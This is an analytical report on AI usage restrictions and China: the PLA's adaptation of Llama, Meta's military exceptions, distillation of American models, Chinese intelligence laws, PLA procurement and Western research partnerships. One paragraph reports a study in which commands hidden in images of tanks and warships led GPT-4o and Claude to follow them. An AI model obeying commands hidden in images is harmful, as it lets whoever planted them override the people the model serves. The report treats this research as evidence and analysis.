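In June 2026, Anthropic could obey an order to exclude foreigners by switching off two models for everyone. Meta, which owns Facebook, cannot do this with Llama, a family of AI models it has released since February 2023, because Llama is open-weight, meaning anyone can download a model's trained parameters and run them on their own computers. Llama's licence forbids military use, but researchers linked to the PLA, China's armed forces, adapted it for military purposes anyway. In November 2024, Meta announced an exception to the ban for US national security agencies, which it later extended to some allies.

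### The ban on military use

Every version of Llama has its own licence. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* makes a separate acceptable use policy part of the agreement, and the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* also requires users to follow one.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids military uses, espionage, weapon development and work on anything the main US arms export rules cover. It lists these, along with operating critical infrastructure, among activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm". Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electric company that may not use Llama to manage the city of Burlington's grid.

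The policy does not distinguish between armies. The only region it treats differently is the European Union, where companies and residents get no rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The policy does not mention China, although the licence requires users to comply with trade law.

Meta has few ways to enforce these restrictions. Once someone has downloaded a model, Meta cannot see their prompts or the model's outputs. The policy gives an email address for reporting violations. If Meta learned of a breach, it could sue or ask websites to remove an adapted model. But it could not disable a copy on someone else's computer, and an American court would have little power over a Chinese military institute.

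### What Chinese researchers built with Llama

Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a defence policy think tank in Washington, reported on 1 November 2024 that PLA-linked researchers were using Llama. The Jamestown report, *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), describes several adaptations, drawing on Chinese journal articles and conference papers. The best known is ChatBIT, which six researchers from three institutions with PLA connections built on Llama 13B, an early version of the model, according to AllSides's (2024) summary of the Reuters report. They trained it further to gather intelligence from public sources and answer questions on military subjects. Cheung cites a March 2024 article in the journal *National Defense Technology*, while Reuters dated the paper to June.

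ChatBIT outperformed Vicuna-13B, another model derived from Llama, on two standard measures of translation and summary quality. It also correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna described incorrectly. The researchers considered ChatBIT ready for military question-answering and operational support, but Reuters noted that they did not say whether anyone had put it into service (Daily Maverick, 2024).

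Two Chinese state arms companies used Llama 2 for tasks closer to combat, though only in simulations. Researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC had the model choose how to jam an enemy's radar, while a separate program handled moment-to-moment tactics. This improved the system's score by about 25 to 31 per cent. Researchers at NORINCO, which makes weapons for the army, explored using Llama 2 to direct simulated forces in training exercises.

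Cheung called the licence's restrictions "paper tigers". That is fair in the PLA's case, since the ban did not stop its researchers and Meta could not take the model back.

### Exceptions for the United States and its allies

On 4 November 2024, three days after the reports about ChatBIT, Meta opened Llama to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the decision without mentioning the PLA's use of the model. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) argued that the world would soon settle on a standard for open AI models, and that democracies would benefit if the standard were American rather than Chinese. The uses he described ranged from summarising aircraft maintenance documents to "planning operations and identifying adversaries'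 vulnerabilities".

Meta soon extended the exception to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance. It then added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the institutions of NATO and the EU, as Kaplan (2025) announced in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*. Euronews reported the additions on 23 September (Galvin, 2025). Meta will consider more countries "in consultation with the US government".

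Kaplan described the new countries as democratic allies of the United States, but so are others, such as Spain, Poland and Norway. These three belong to NATO, but Meta named only NATO's institutions, so the ban still seems to apply to the countries' own armed forces. Meta calls its approach "step-by-step", which may fully explain why it left them out.

Neither announcement named a military use that Meta would still refuse, such as mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Both made governments responsible for using AI ethically and in line with international law. This position is close to the "any lawful use" standard that the Pentagon later demanded from other developers.

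### Whether the exception created an inconsistency

The exception did create an inconsistency with Meta's written policy. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, after announcing the exception, and the model's policy still bans military use. A reader of the policy would conclude that the US Army may not use the model. Meta hints otherwise in its FAQ, where it says that government agencies and others can email the company about prohibited uses and that it considers their requests "on a case-by-case basis". Anthropic's government clause is vague, but at least it appears in the policy it qualifies.

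The exception also seems to have acknowledged existing work by contractors, some of whom had probably started before it was announced, perhaps with private permission. Clegg was "pleased to confirm" the arrangement and wrote that Lockheed Martin had incorporated Llama into its AI development system. Scale AI was adapting the model for national security missions. The PLA-linked researchers had also used Llama without waiting for permission, so the ban mainly restricted organisations that obeyed the licence and had no special arrangement with Meta.

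Meta's stated reason for the ban, the risk of death or injury, does not explain the exception. That risk is at least as great when an allied army plans an operation as when Burlington's electric company manages its grid, but only the army can get permission on the grounds of national security. Since November 2024, the military ban has in effect been a customer restriction that depends on which government is asking. Such a rule can be principled. Meta has said it wanted to support democratic allies, and it should put that reason in the policy.

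One could defend the exception as a response to the PLA, on the grounds that if China's military ignores the ban, keeping it for everyone else puts the United States at a disadvantage. Clegg did not make this argument. A company could use the same argument to drop any restriction that an adversary ignores, including Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons.

### The licences for Meta's newer models

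Meta has since licensed newer models differently. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a laptop, under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that does not restrict how people use the software. Under that licence alone, a PLA laboratory would have the same rights as the US Army. The *Meta AI* page of Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, also mentions a usage policy, which might restore some restrictions.

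On 15 October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, more than 60 times as many as the Llama model behind ChatBIT, and can run on two desktop computers. It has a new Muse Model License, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes only as having "limited commercial terms". The ban in Llama 4's policy therefore remains but does not automatically cover Meta's most capable open model.

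### The 2026 papers on distillation

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models on servers they control or on their cloud partners' servers, so they can refuse a customer. But the models' answers leave those servers, and other developers can train their own models on them, which is called distillation. In July 2026 Reuters published an investigation of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, including research that the Jamestown Foundation had compiled and shared with it. According to TechRadar, Reuters found that PLA-linked researchers had distilled OpenAI's and Anthropic's models into small systems they could run locally.

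*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), which Jamestown published on 30 July, reviews dozens of papers from 2024 to 2026. In the clearest military example, members of a PLA unit, possibly part of the Rocket Force, distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarise code almost as well. Researchers at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, used answers from OpenAI's InstructGPT to improve a model. A team at the North University of China, which has its roots in the arms industry, distilled Claude into a text classifier and proposed using it to monitor social media.

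Several of Cheung's other examples do not show anyone copying an American model. Researchers at Nanjing University of Science and Technology tested models for weaknesses by hiding written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and reported that GPT-4o and two versions of Claude followed them. Cheung also presents a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to conceal a model's origins, but its title and Cheung's own endnote describe a way to hide tampering in a model that several parties train together. Judging by the titles, Cheung has also mixed up three of the endnotes. The main finding still holds, but the number of papers is a poor measure of how much copying took place.

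The papers are also weak evidence about the systems that Chinese forces use. They describe experiments and proposals, and a code summariser that works in a laboratory may never reach a military unit. Cheung argues that the papers understate China's current abilities because Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, so the experiments used American models from 2023 and 2024. This is plausible, and military researchers have good reason to keep their best work secret. But the delay does not show that later experiments succeeded or that anyone deployed the results.

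### What the PLA tries to buy

Procurement records are better evidence of what the PLA wants to use, and they mostly mention Chinese models. In October 2025 Reuters reported, in an article carried by the Taipei Times, that a dozen PLA tenders from that year indicated the use of DeepSeek's models, while only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. NORINCO had unveiled a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle that could autonomously carry out combat-support operations at 50 kilometres per hour. Tenders show only what a buyer wanted, and Reuters could not establish whether the developers had built every product in the documents.

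DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the PLA can run them without Llama or an OpenAI account. The PLA may still benefit indirectly from American technology. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which draws on thousands of PLA procurement documents, concludes that the PLA is buying models "trained on U.S. compute or distilled from U.S. models". CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* also found evidence that the PLA uses Chinese language models trained on American chips. If a Chinese developer distils a model from Claude and the PLA downloads it, the PLA benefits from Claude without accepting Anthropic's usage policy. The distilled model may also lack Claude's safeguards.

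### The dispute over distillation

In April 2026 the White House alleged "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

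The officials are right that distillation is standard. Meta made Muse Glimmer by distilling its own larger model (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Since Llama 3.1, Meta has also let users train other models on Llama's outputs if they give credit. But the American complaint is about permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, and the Chinese answer does not address that.

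Breaking a company's terms is not necessarily a crime, however. Cheung describes a paper by Han Shuo, a scholar at Xiangtan University, who considers the American companies' clauses practically unenforceable. Han argues that copyright protects how something is expressed, whereas distillation reproduces what a model can do. He proposes that China let its developers distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the owners object.

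People also disagree about how much distillation has helped China. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Cheung, who is very critical of the practice, considers it important but "not decisive".

The public evidence is inconclusive. In one study, a team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences bypassed the identities that Chinese models had been trained to give and asked the models where they came from. Qwen-Max's answers identified it as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3's named OpenAI as its creator. This suggests that both models were trained on text generated by American models. It does not show how much of that text was used, or whether the developers collected it directly from the American models or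 picked it up from the web.

### Even wording and even enforcement

A company's rule can apply equally to everyone but bind only those who choose to obey it or whom the company can cut off. Suppose an electric company in Vermont, Spain's defence ministry and a PLA laboratory all want to use Llama 4 for something its policy forbids. The electric company will probably comply because Meta could sue it, and the ministry will probably ask for an exception, but the laboratory can download the model and start work.

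Developers of closed models have more control because they can close accounts, as Anthropic does under its ban on Chinese-owned customers. But the customer keeps any answers it has already saved. US export controls have a similar limit. As TechRadar points out, they restrict the chips needed to train the best models but cannot restrict the text those models produce.

ChatBIT reflects a failure of enforcement. It is poor evidence that Meta favours some armies over others, because the company did not choose to exempt the PLA. The exceptions Meta made for the United States and its allies are much better evidence of a double standard.

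Meta also chooses whether to publish a model's weights, and since November 2024 it has had strong reason to know that a licence will not keep them from the PLA. If Meta considered a model too dangerous for China's military, the only restriction likely to work would be withholding the weights, but this would also keep them from the allied governments and independent developers it wants to help. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it reported that the model had met its safety thresholds and had received extra safety training because the weights would be public. However, a laboratory that has the weights can retrain the model, which could undo that safety training.

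## What China's laws require of companies and researchers

Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies partly because it believes the Chinese state can legally compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Critics of working with Chinese partners also point to military-civil fusion, China's strategy of using civilian research, companies and data for military purposes, and military resources for civilian ones. These arguments need different evidence, because legal compulsion would make even an unwilling company a risk, and a company that wants military contracts is a risk even if no law could force it to help.

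### The laws usually cited

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 has the broadest wording. Under Article 7, organisations and citizens "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law" (translation from Tanner, 2017, *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*). Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand this help. Articles 16 and 17 let officials question people, examine their files and commandeer communications equipment, vehicles and buildings. Anyone who "obstructs" intelligence work risks detention or prosecution, but the law does not define obstruction or distinguish it from declining to help. China Justice Observer (2020) dates the current version to April 2018.

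The Cybersecurity Law, which China amended in October 2025, is more specific. Article 30 requires network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security agencies when they are lawfully protecting national security or investigating crimes, according to CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). A network operator is anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, so the term almost certainly covers nearly every technology company and university.

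The penalty for refusing is small. Under Article 70, as translated into Japanese in *国家安全保障に係る主要な法制度* (2026) by JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, the authorities first order the operator to comply. If it still refuses, or the case is serious, they can fine it 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $74,000). The managers responsible face smaller fines.

Article 35 of the Data Security Law, in force since 2021, covers police and security agencies' requests for data. The draft version, Article 32, required these agencies to "undergo strict approval procedures" before consulting data, and required organisations and individuals to cooperate. DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, thought the draft rule might be a step towards limiting the Intelligence Law, since it at least assumes that officials need someone's approval.

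The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 is mainly for war and similar emergencies. Once the state has ordered a mobilisation, it can requisition civilian equipment and premises, which their owners must accept (Articles 54 and 55). The army could take over a laboratory's computers this way during a war, but the power does not cover ordinary peacetime requests. The National Security Law of 2015 does not require a mobilisation order. WireScreen, a data company, summarises its Article 77 as requiring everyone under Chinese jurisdiction to give state security agencies "necessary support and assistance".

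These duties may extend beyond China's borders. In *Kinas underrättelselag*, a briefing from the Swedish National China Centre, Carlsson (2025) concluded that the Intelligence Law covers a foreign company's branch in China but not its parent abroad. However, the law seems to cover a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries, because a company's nationality generally follows its parent's headquarters or main place of business. The Chinese parent could therefore instruct them to cooperate with Chinese intelligence. This supports Anthropic's decision to look at who controls a customer rather than where it is incorporated.

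For researchers, the duty depends on citizenship, so in principle it still applies to a Chinese scientist at a university in Sweden. Carlsson warned that citizenship may matter less in practice, because the state can put pressure on anyone who has relatives or property in China. Chinese partners also have to protect state secrets and a vaguer category of "work secrets", and they are liable for leaks to foreigners. If joint research unexpectedly produces sensitive information, a Chinese laboratory might have to pass it to its government and withhold it from its foreign partner.

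### How much the state can compel

Tanner read the Intelligence Law as imposing a broad, open-ended duty to help the state on request. The law does not define "intelligence work" or explicitly allow anyone to refuse. It also adopts Xi Jinping's "comprehensive" concept of national security, which can include economic, social and cultural matters. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), a US government agency, warned that China's security laws may also compel Chinese employees of American firms to assist its intelligence services.

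A narrower reading relies on the law's qualifications. Article 7 requires cooperation "according to law", and agencies can demand help only when acting legally. The drafting history is ambiguous. A May 2017 draft named enterprises among those who had to assist, while the final text mentions only organisations and citizens. Tanner thought the drafters had been made to soften the law, though he doubted this would help companies much. Carlsson thought they chose a general word so that the law would cover every type of organisation. Her reading seems more natural, since a company is an organisation.

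The Chinese government accepts that this duty exists but denies that the duty requires companies to spy abroad. According to the Financial Times, Zhang Yesui, then a vice foreign minister, said that organisations and citizens must assist national intelligence work, but that "China asks companies to strictly abide by local laws" in other countries. A foreign ministry spokesperson has said that Chinese institutions do not require companies to install backdoors (hidden means of access) in their products.

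Zhang's assurance helps only where local law forbids what the Chinese state wants. If a Singapore subsidiary used Claude to improve its software and then shared the results with its parent in Shenzhen, it might not break any Singaporean law.

To try to settle the question, the telecoms manufacturer Huawei commissioned a 37-page opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, and submitted it to the American telecoms regulator. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* questioned the firm's independence because its managing partner was also a deputy Communist Party secretary. Huawei also cited a review by the international firm Clifford Chance, which contained a disclaimer that it "should not be construed as constituting a legal opinion" on Chinese law.

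Several Western researchers think the exact wording of China's laws matters less than the Party's power. The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* conceded that Huawei might be technically right that no law explicitly compels backdoors, but argued that the new laws only formalised existing practice and that the Party places its own interests above the law. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes the 2017 law as the first official authorisation of intelligence work in the People's Republic, although the agencies had been working long before. Carlsson concluded that basic power relations and custom make it hard for companies and individuals to resist the authorities, with or without a statute.

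The small fine in the Cybersecurity Law fits this view. A fine of $74,000 is negligible for a company the size of ByteDance, so if such companies reliably comply, something else must be motivating them. That could be the risk of prosecution under the Intelligence Law, but it could equally be the risk of losing licences or state contracts, or of trouble for the founder.

If Anthropic's real concern is informal power, its statement that companies can be legally compelled makes the case weakly. An argument based on informal power is harder to refute with a law firm's opinion, but it is also harder to test, because informal pressure leaves few public records. It also distinguishes China less clearly from the Gulf monarchies, whose rulers have informal power over companies too.

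### American powers of compulsion

The United States can also compel its companies to help, for example by ordering them to hand over foreigners' communications under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The FBI can demand certain customer records through a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval and often bars the company from telling anyone about it. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of other work. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Act against Anthropic, so no court has decided whether the government can use it to force a company to drop its usage restrictions.

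American companies have a clearer right to challenge these demands in court. Tanner noted that companies and foundations had filed many lawsuits over national security letters and their secrecy clauses. Yahoo, however, lost its challenge to an order under a predecessor of Section 702. It refused to comply in 2007, lost before a secret court in 2008, and gave in after the government asked for fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo's identity in the case did not become public until 2013.

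China's Intelligence Law lets companies complain about agencies that exceed their powers, but possibly only to the agencies themselves. The law has no procedure for suing or for suspending an improper demand. A company might also struggle to find a lawyer willing to take its case, because rules from 2016 punish lawyers for statements or actions deemed to threaten national security. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Increasingly Global Legal Reach* (2023) argues that the Party treats courts as a tool of its policy and not as neutral arbiters. The commission advises Congress and is not a neutral observer of China, but Carlsson also found that official demands are hard to resist because the legal system is integrated with the party-state.

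The United States and China differ less in secrecy. American surveillance orders can stay secret for years, and Chinese organisations must protect any intelligence secrets they learn. But the US government publishes estimates of how many foreigners it targets under Section 702, and has published detailed definitions and limits for intelligence work in Executive Order 12333. Tanner contrasted these with the undefined terms in China's law.

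Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that an American company can publicly refuse its government, sue it and stay in business, though the consequences may be severe. The Strategist's *Much ado about Huawei (part 2)* doubts that any Chinese company is free to "go its own way" on sensitive or strategic matters, because those that want to resist have fewer ways to do so.

The US government's power to compel companies is therefore a poor reason to treat American and Chinese companies alike. An American company has a better chance of refusing an improper demand, and outsiders have a better chance of hearing about it. But these advantages mostly protect companies and Americans. A German whose emails are on an American server has little protection from surveillance under Section 702, however independent American courts are. A developer that refused Chinese companies because of China's courts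 would also have to consider the courts in its other customers' countries. Microsoft's exception for inferring sensitive attributes, for example, applies only in countries with an independent judiciary.

### Military-civil fusion in practice

The PLA relies mostly on military-civil fusion, and little on legal compulsion, to obtain AI from civilian companies and universities. This strategy works through plans, investment and procurement. No single statute appears to enact it, and China did not write any of the five laws above to do so. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, describe the strategy as "a wide range of policy reforms and strategic objectives".

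Military-civil fusion has its origins in 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the term in 2007, and Xi Jinping made fusion central to his defence policy. Deng mainly wanted the arms industry to help the civilian economy, while Xi also wants the PLA to draw on civilian technology and more civilian firms to compete for its contracts.

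The Chinese government has used the term "military-civil fusion" less in public in recent years. McFaul and colleagues found the reasons unclear but thought the goals had not changed. Official plans now tend to name the intended result, an "integrated national strategic system", so a recent plan that omits the word "fusion" doesn't show that the policy has ended.

McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied the extent to which the PLA buys AI from outside the traditional arms industry. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They identified the notices with keywords and an OpenAI model, and people resolved disagreements between the two. They defined AI-related contracts broadly, including drones, data processing and simulators as well as language models.

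In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers studied the 338 that won two or more, counting subsidiaries with their parents where they could, and sorted them into three categories. In this table, the number of contracts for state-owned firms is an estimate based on the study's averages. The researchers reported the other figures directly.

| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Total disclosed value | Average disclosed value |
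|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Firms reporting no state ownership | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

State-owned firms therefore won about a quarter of these contracts but 63 per cent of the disclosed value. Among them, China Electronics Technology Group won the most contracts, with 90. The "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that work closely with the PLA, won 114, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92. Of the 15 suppliers with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned firms or research institutions tied to the defence sector.

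Firms that reported no state ownership won nearly half of the contracts, but these were mostly small. Two-thirds of the firms were founded after 2010. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone. It is one of the first firms without state ownership known to have supplied the PLA with a complete weapon system.

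Some of these firms are private only in a loose sense. A former deputy chief engineer at an institute of the state aircraft maker AVIC founded Tengden, and two regional governments later made large investments in it. McFaul and colleagues relied on companies' own reports of their ownership, and expected many to have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

The study shows that fusion works to some extent. Newer firms do sell AI to the PLA, and they won about 61 per cent of the contracts for which they were listed as bidders, much the same rate as state-owned firms. The comparison is rough because each notice names at most three bidders. The researchers could not tell whether the strategy had brought these firms in or China's technology industry had simply grown. They also had no access to classified contracts. Since the PLA has usually bought major weapons directly from state-owned firms, the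 newcomers' share of its spending may be smaller than the public notices suggest. The disclosed contract values totalled $535.5 million over two years, while China's annual military budget is several hundred billion dollars.

The records also suggest that the PLA had little need to force anyone. The notices list 3,789 organisations that bid for at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues say the rewards attracted them, including government subsidies, better margins than in the civilian market and access to later contracts that the PLA does not advertise. A bid is a more direct reason for caution about a particular Chinese partner than Article 7 of the Intelligence Law, because the partner chose to make it. But since most companies in China do not appear in these records, the bids are a weaker reason to ban every Chinese-owned company.

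A foreign partner would have trouble relying on an institution's reputation instead. Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tsinghua University, both civilian universities with well-known defence links, won 15 and seven contracts respectively. But the PLA also bought from universities that foreigners considered fairly safe. East China Normal University won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles navigate. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that rates Chinese universities by their military ties, had listed the university as low risk. Beijing University of Technology, which the institute had not rated, won three contracts, including one for hardware that lets swarms of unmanned vehicles navigate together.

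## Research partnerships with Chinese institutions

Some of the Chinese universities that sell AI to the PLA also write papers with American and European laboratories. Usage policies and customer restrictions do not normally cover such work, because a co-author is not a customer and may never use a company's products. A company could refuse to sell to a Chinese university and still do research with its staff. Whether it treats research partners consistently depends on how it chooses them, and companies publish very little about that.

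### Google's Beijing centre and Project Maven

Google signed its contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, in September 2017. Three months later it announced an AI research centre in Beijing. Li (2017), then chief scientist at Google AI, wrote in *Opening the Google AI China Center* that AI "and its benefits have no borders". Li was to lead a team that would do basic research, publish it, and pay for conferences and workshops with Chinese researchers.

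Google's staff protested against Project Maven, but they are not known to have protested on the same scale against the Beijing centre. On 1 June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would let the Maven contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

On 14 March 2019, the month the contract ran out, Senator Josh Hawley compared the two decisions at a Senate hearing. General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed that Google's work in China indirectly helped the Chinese military, then called it "more of a direct benefit". Patrick Shanahan, the acting defence secretary, complained of Google's "lack of willingness to support DOD programs". The transcript is in *Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing “Direct Benefit” to China’s Military*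 (2019), from Senator Hawley's office. On Twitter, President Trump also accused Google of helping China's military but not America's.

Dunford explained his reasoning a week later in an interview covered in Nextgov's *‘This is Not About Me and Google,’ Says Dunford* (2019). He argued that a company doing business in China must typically accept a Communist Party cell, and that the company's intellectual property will reach the Chinese military through that cell. He saw no meaningful difference between the Party, the government and the military. He did not give an example of anything the military had obtained from Google this way.

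Google replied that it was not working with the Chinese military but was working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity, recruiting and health care. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met Dunford and Trump on 27 March, and Trump was satisfied afterward. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*, Elsa Kania, who studied Chinese military technology at a Washington think tank, saw no definitive public evidence that Google's activities had directly helped the PLA. But she found it "noteworthy" that Google's current and potential partners included Fudan and Tsinghua, two universities committed to military-civil fusion.

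Hawley compared two different kinds of work. Project Maven was a contract to analyse surveillance video for an army, while the Beijing centre did basic research and intended to publish it, which would make it equally available to the Pentagon and the PLA. Google would have been inconsistent if it had refused drone work for the Pentagon and accepted it from the PLA, but nobody produced evidence that it had. The critics did find a gap in Google's rules, however. The AI Principles it adopted in 2018 listed applications it would not pursue, and that list did not cover research such as a joint paper with Tsinghua.

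Google disbanded the centre about two years after announcing it, and has since added a note to Li's post that reads "We do not conduct AI research in China." Google also now supplies AI for classified Pentagon work, so its position is nearly the opposite of the one Hawley attacked.

### Microsoft Research Asia

Microsoft had a more direct link to the PLA. Schwartz's *Microsoft worked with Chinese military university on artificial intelligence* (2019) reports that researchers at Microsoft Research Asia, the company's large Beijing laboratory, published three papers with scholars from the National University of Defence Technology between March and November 2018. The Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, oversees the university. The topics included face analysis and machine reading, in which a computer answers questions about a text (Inquirer, *Microsoft's work with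 Chinese military university raises eyebrows*, 2019). These technologies have many civilian uses but could also help a state watch or censor its citizens.

Microsoft says its principle against supplying technology for mass surveillance of civilians was already in force when the papers appeared. Microsoft could argue that publishing a method for analysing faces is different from selling a surveillance system. The wording of the principle would support that argument, because it restricts what Microsoft supplies to customers and does not restrict its choice of co-authors.

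In spring 2022, news leaked on a Beijing university's online forum that the laboratory had stopped recruiting interns from the Seven Sons of National Defence and from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. According to later accounts, the restriction covered every Chinese university on the Entity List, a US Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American technology. *Microsoft Research Asia Stops Recruiting Interns from Chinese Universities*, an issue of Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter on Chinese AI, describes widespread confusion about the change. Some people dated it to late 2021, while a former employee thought it went back to the 2019 reporting, and nobody seemed sure which universities it covered. It did not apply to graduates who took permanent jobs, who would presumably learn more than interns.

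Microsoft Research Asia still works with Chinese universities. Microsoft's *Talent Program Project Management Intern*, an advertisement for a post in Beijing or Shanghai, mentions collaborative research, joint laboratories, visiting scholars and internships. Microsoft's *StarLeap Program* (2025) describes another scheme for students, which the laboratory launched in October 2025. A separate programme that runs until January 2027 brings in lecturers from universities that already collaborate with Microsoft Research. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that Microsoft closed an AI laboratory in Shanghai in early 2025, but that laboratory was not part of the Beijing operation.

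Amazon, Apple and IBM also had research centres in China in 2019, and IBM has since shut its AI laboratory there. None of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia appears to have published a rule on which Chinese institutions its researchers may work with. But one European company told the German think tank MERICS that it no longer works with Chinese universities on the Entity List. A company would lose little by publishing such a rule, and outsiders could then check whether its papers comply.

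### How joint research could help an army

Dunford assumed that research in China reaches the PLA but was vague about how. It can do so by at least four routes, and a partnership adds much more to some than to others.

A PLA engineer can read a published Stanford paper whether or not a Chinese scientist helped to write it. A research partner also learns what the paper leaves out, such as which experiments failed, how to choose the settings and why the team picked this problem over another, and knows the result months before publication. MERICS's *AI entanglements* likewise says that Chinese researchers can use published foreign work anyway, and that "meaningful knowledge transfers" can happen while the research is under way.

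A case from Duke University shows how much research can be transferred before publication, although it concerns materials, not AI. In 2006 a Duke laboratory with US Air Force funding built a prototype "invisibility cloak" that deflected microwaves. Ruopeng Liu, a Chinese doctoral student on the project, encouraged a collaboration with a laboratory in China, and Duke's staff approved it. Liu allegedly also passed on unpublished research without Duke's knowledge, and Duke lost the chance to publish some of its own findings first. *Fox in the Henhouse*, the report by the Select Committee on the CCP that recounts the case, adds that Chinese state media reported in 2018 that a factory was mass-producing stealth materials of this kind. The committee thinks they probably went into fighter aircraft.

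Code and data are the second route. If researchers put everything in a public repository, a partner gets nothing that a stranger couldn't download. The PLA can also download whole models, as its researchers did with Llama. Private code gives a partner more, because a ten-page paper may omit details that take an outsider months to work out, while a partner who has the program can run it. Labelled training data can be even more valuable. A university's export control officer told MERICS that a national authority had recently ordered the university to stop a project with a Chinese defence university because it involved AI software with potential military uses, even though the software was not on any control list.

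Partnerships also train people, who leave with skills that papers don't contain. An internship at Microsoft Research Asia teaches a student how a leading laboratory chooses problems, runs experiments and notices mistakes. Sun Jian, who worked there, later became chief scientist of Megvii, a Chinese facial recognition company. France's computer science institute helped to set up a joint laboratory in Beijing in 1997, partly to strengthen Chinese research. Its Chinese host, the Institute of Automation, is now world-class and also works extensively with China's police. Neither example proves that the foreign partner caused these outcomes, but both show that the transfer of skills is hard to control, because the skills are general and can't be taken back.

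Access to computing is the only benefit of a partnership that published research cannot provide even in part. A laboratory that cannot buy advanced chips because of export controls could run its experiments on a partner's machines. In *Containment Breach*, the Select Committee on the CCP accuses the US Department of Energy, which owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers, of letting people from China's defence research base use them through researchers it funds. The committee wrote that these people "may" exploit this access. It also found that American-funded researchers had used China's national supercomputing centres, which are themselves under US restrictions. The owner of the machines can end a partner's access at any time, but cannot take back results the partner already has.

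### What the co-authorship studies counted

Most of the statistical evidence comes from counting joint papers, which are easy to find because authors list their employers and often their funders. The four main studies have different aims and cover different fields.

| Study | Papers examined | Joint papers | With defence-linked partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERICS | European–Chinese AI papers in English, 2017–2022 | 36,951 | 16,386 (44 per cent) |
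| Select Committee on the CCP | Research in any field with US defence funding or support, June 2023–June 2025 | about 1,400 | over 700 |
| Select Committee on the CCP | Research in any field with US energy funding or support, June 2023–June 2025 | about 4,350 | about 2,200 |
| Strategy Risks and the Human Rights Foundation | Papers by two Chinese AI laboratories with overseas co-authors since 2020 | about 3,000 | no separate count |

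The last study, *Shared Labs, Shared Harm*, came out in December 2025. Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) summarises its findings. The study covers Zhejiang Lab, which works with six PLA institutes, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. The Shanghai institute's director is a senior scientist at China Electronics Technology Group, which won the most contracts in the study of PLA procurement and built a policing system that the authorities used to detain people in Xinjiang. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Oxford and other leading universities co-wrote papers with the laboratories on subjects that included tracking several people at once and recognising people by their gait.

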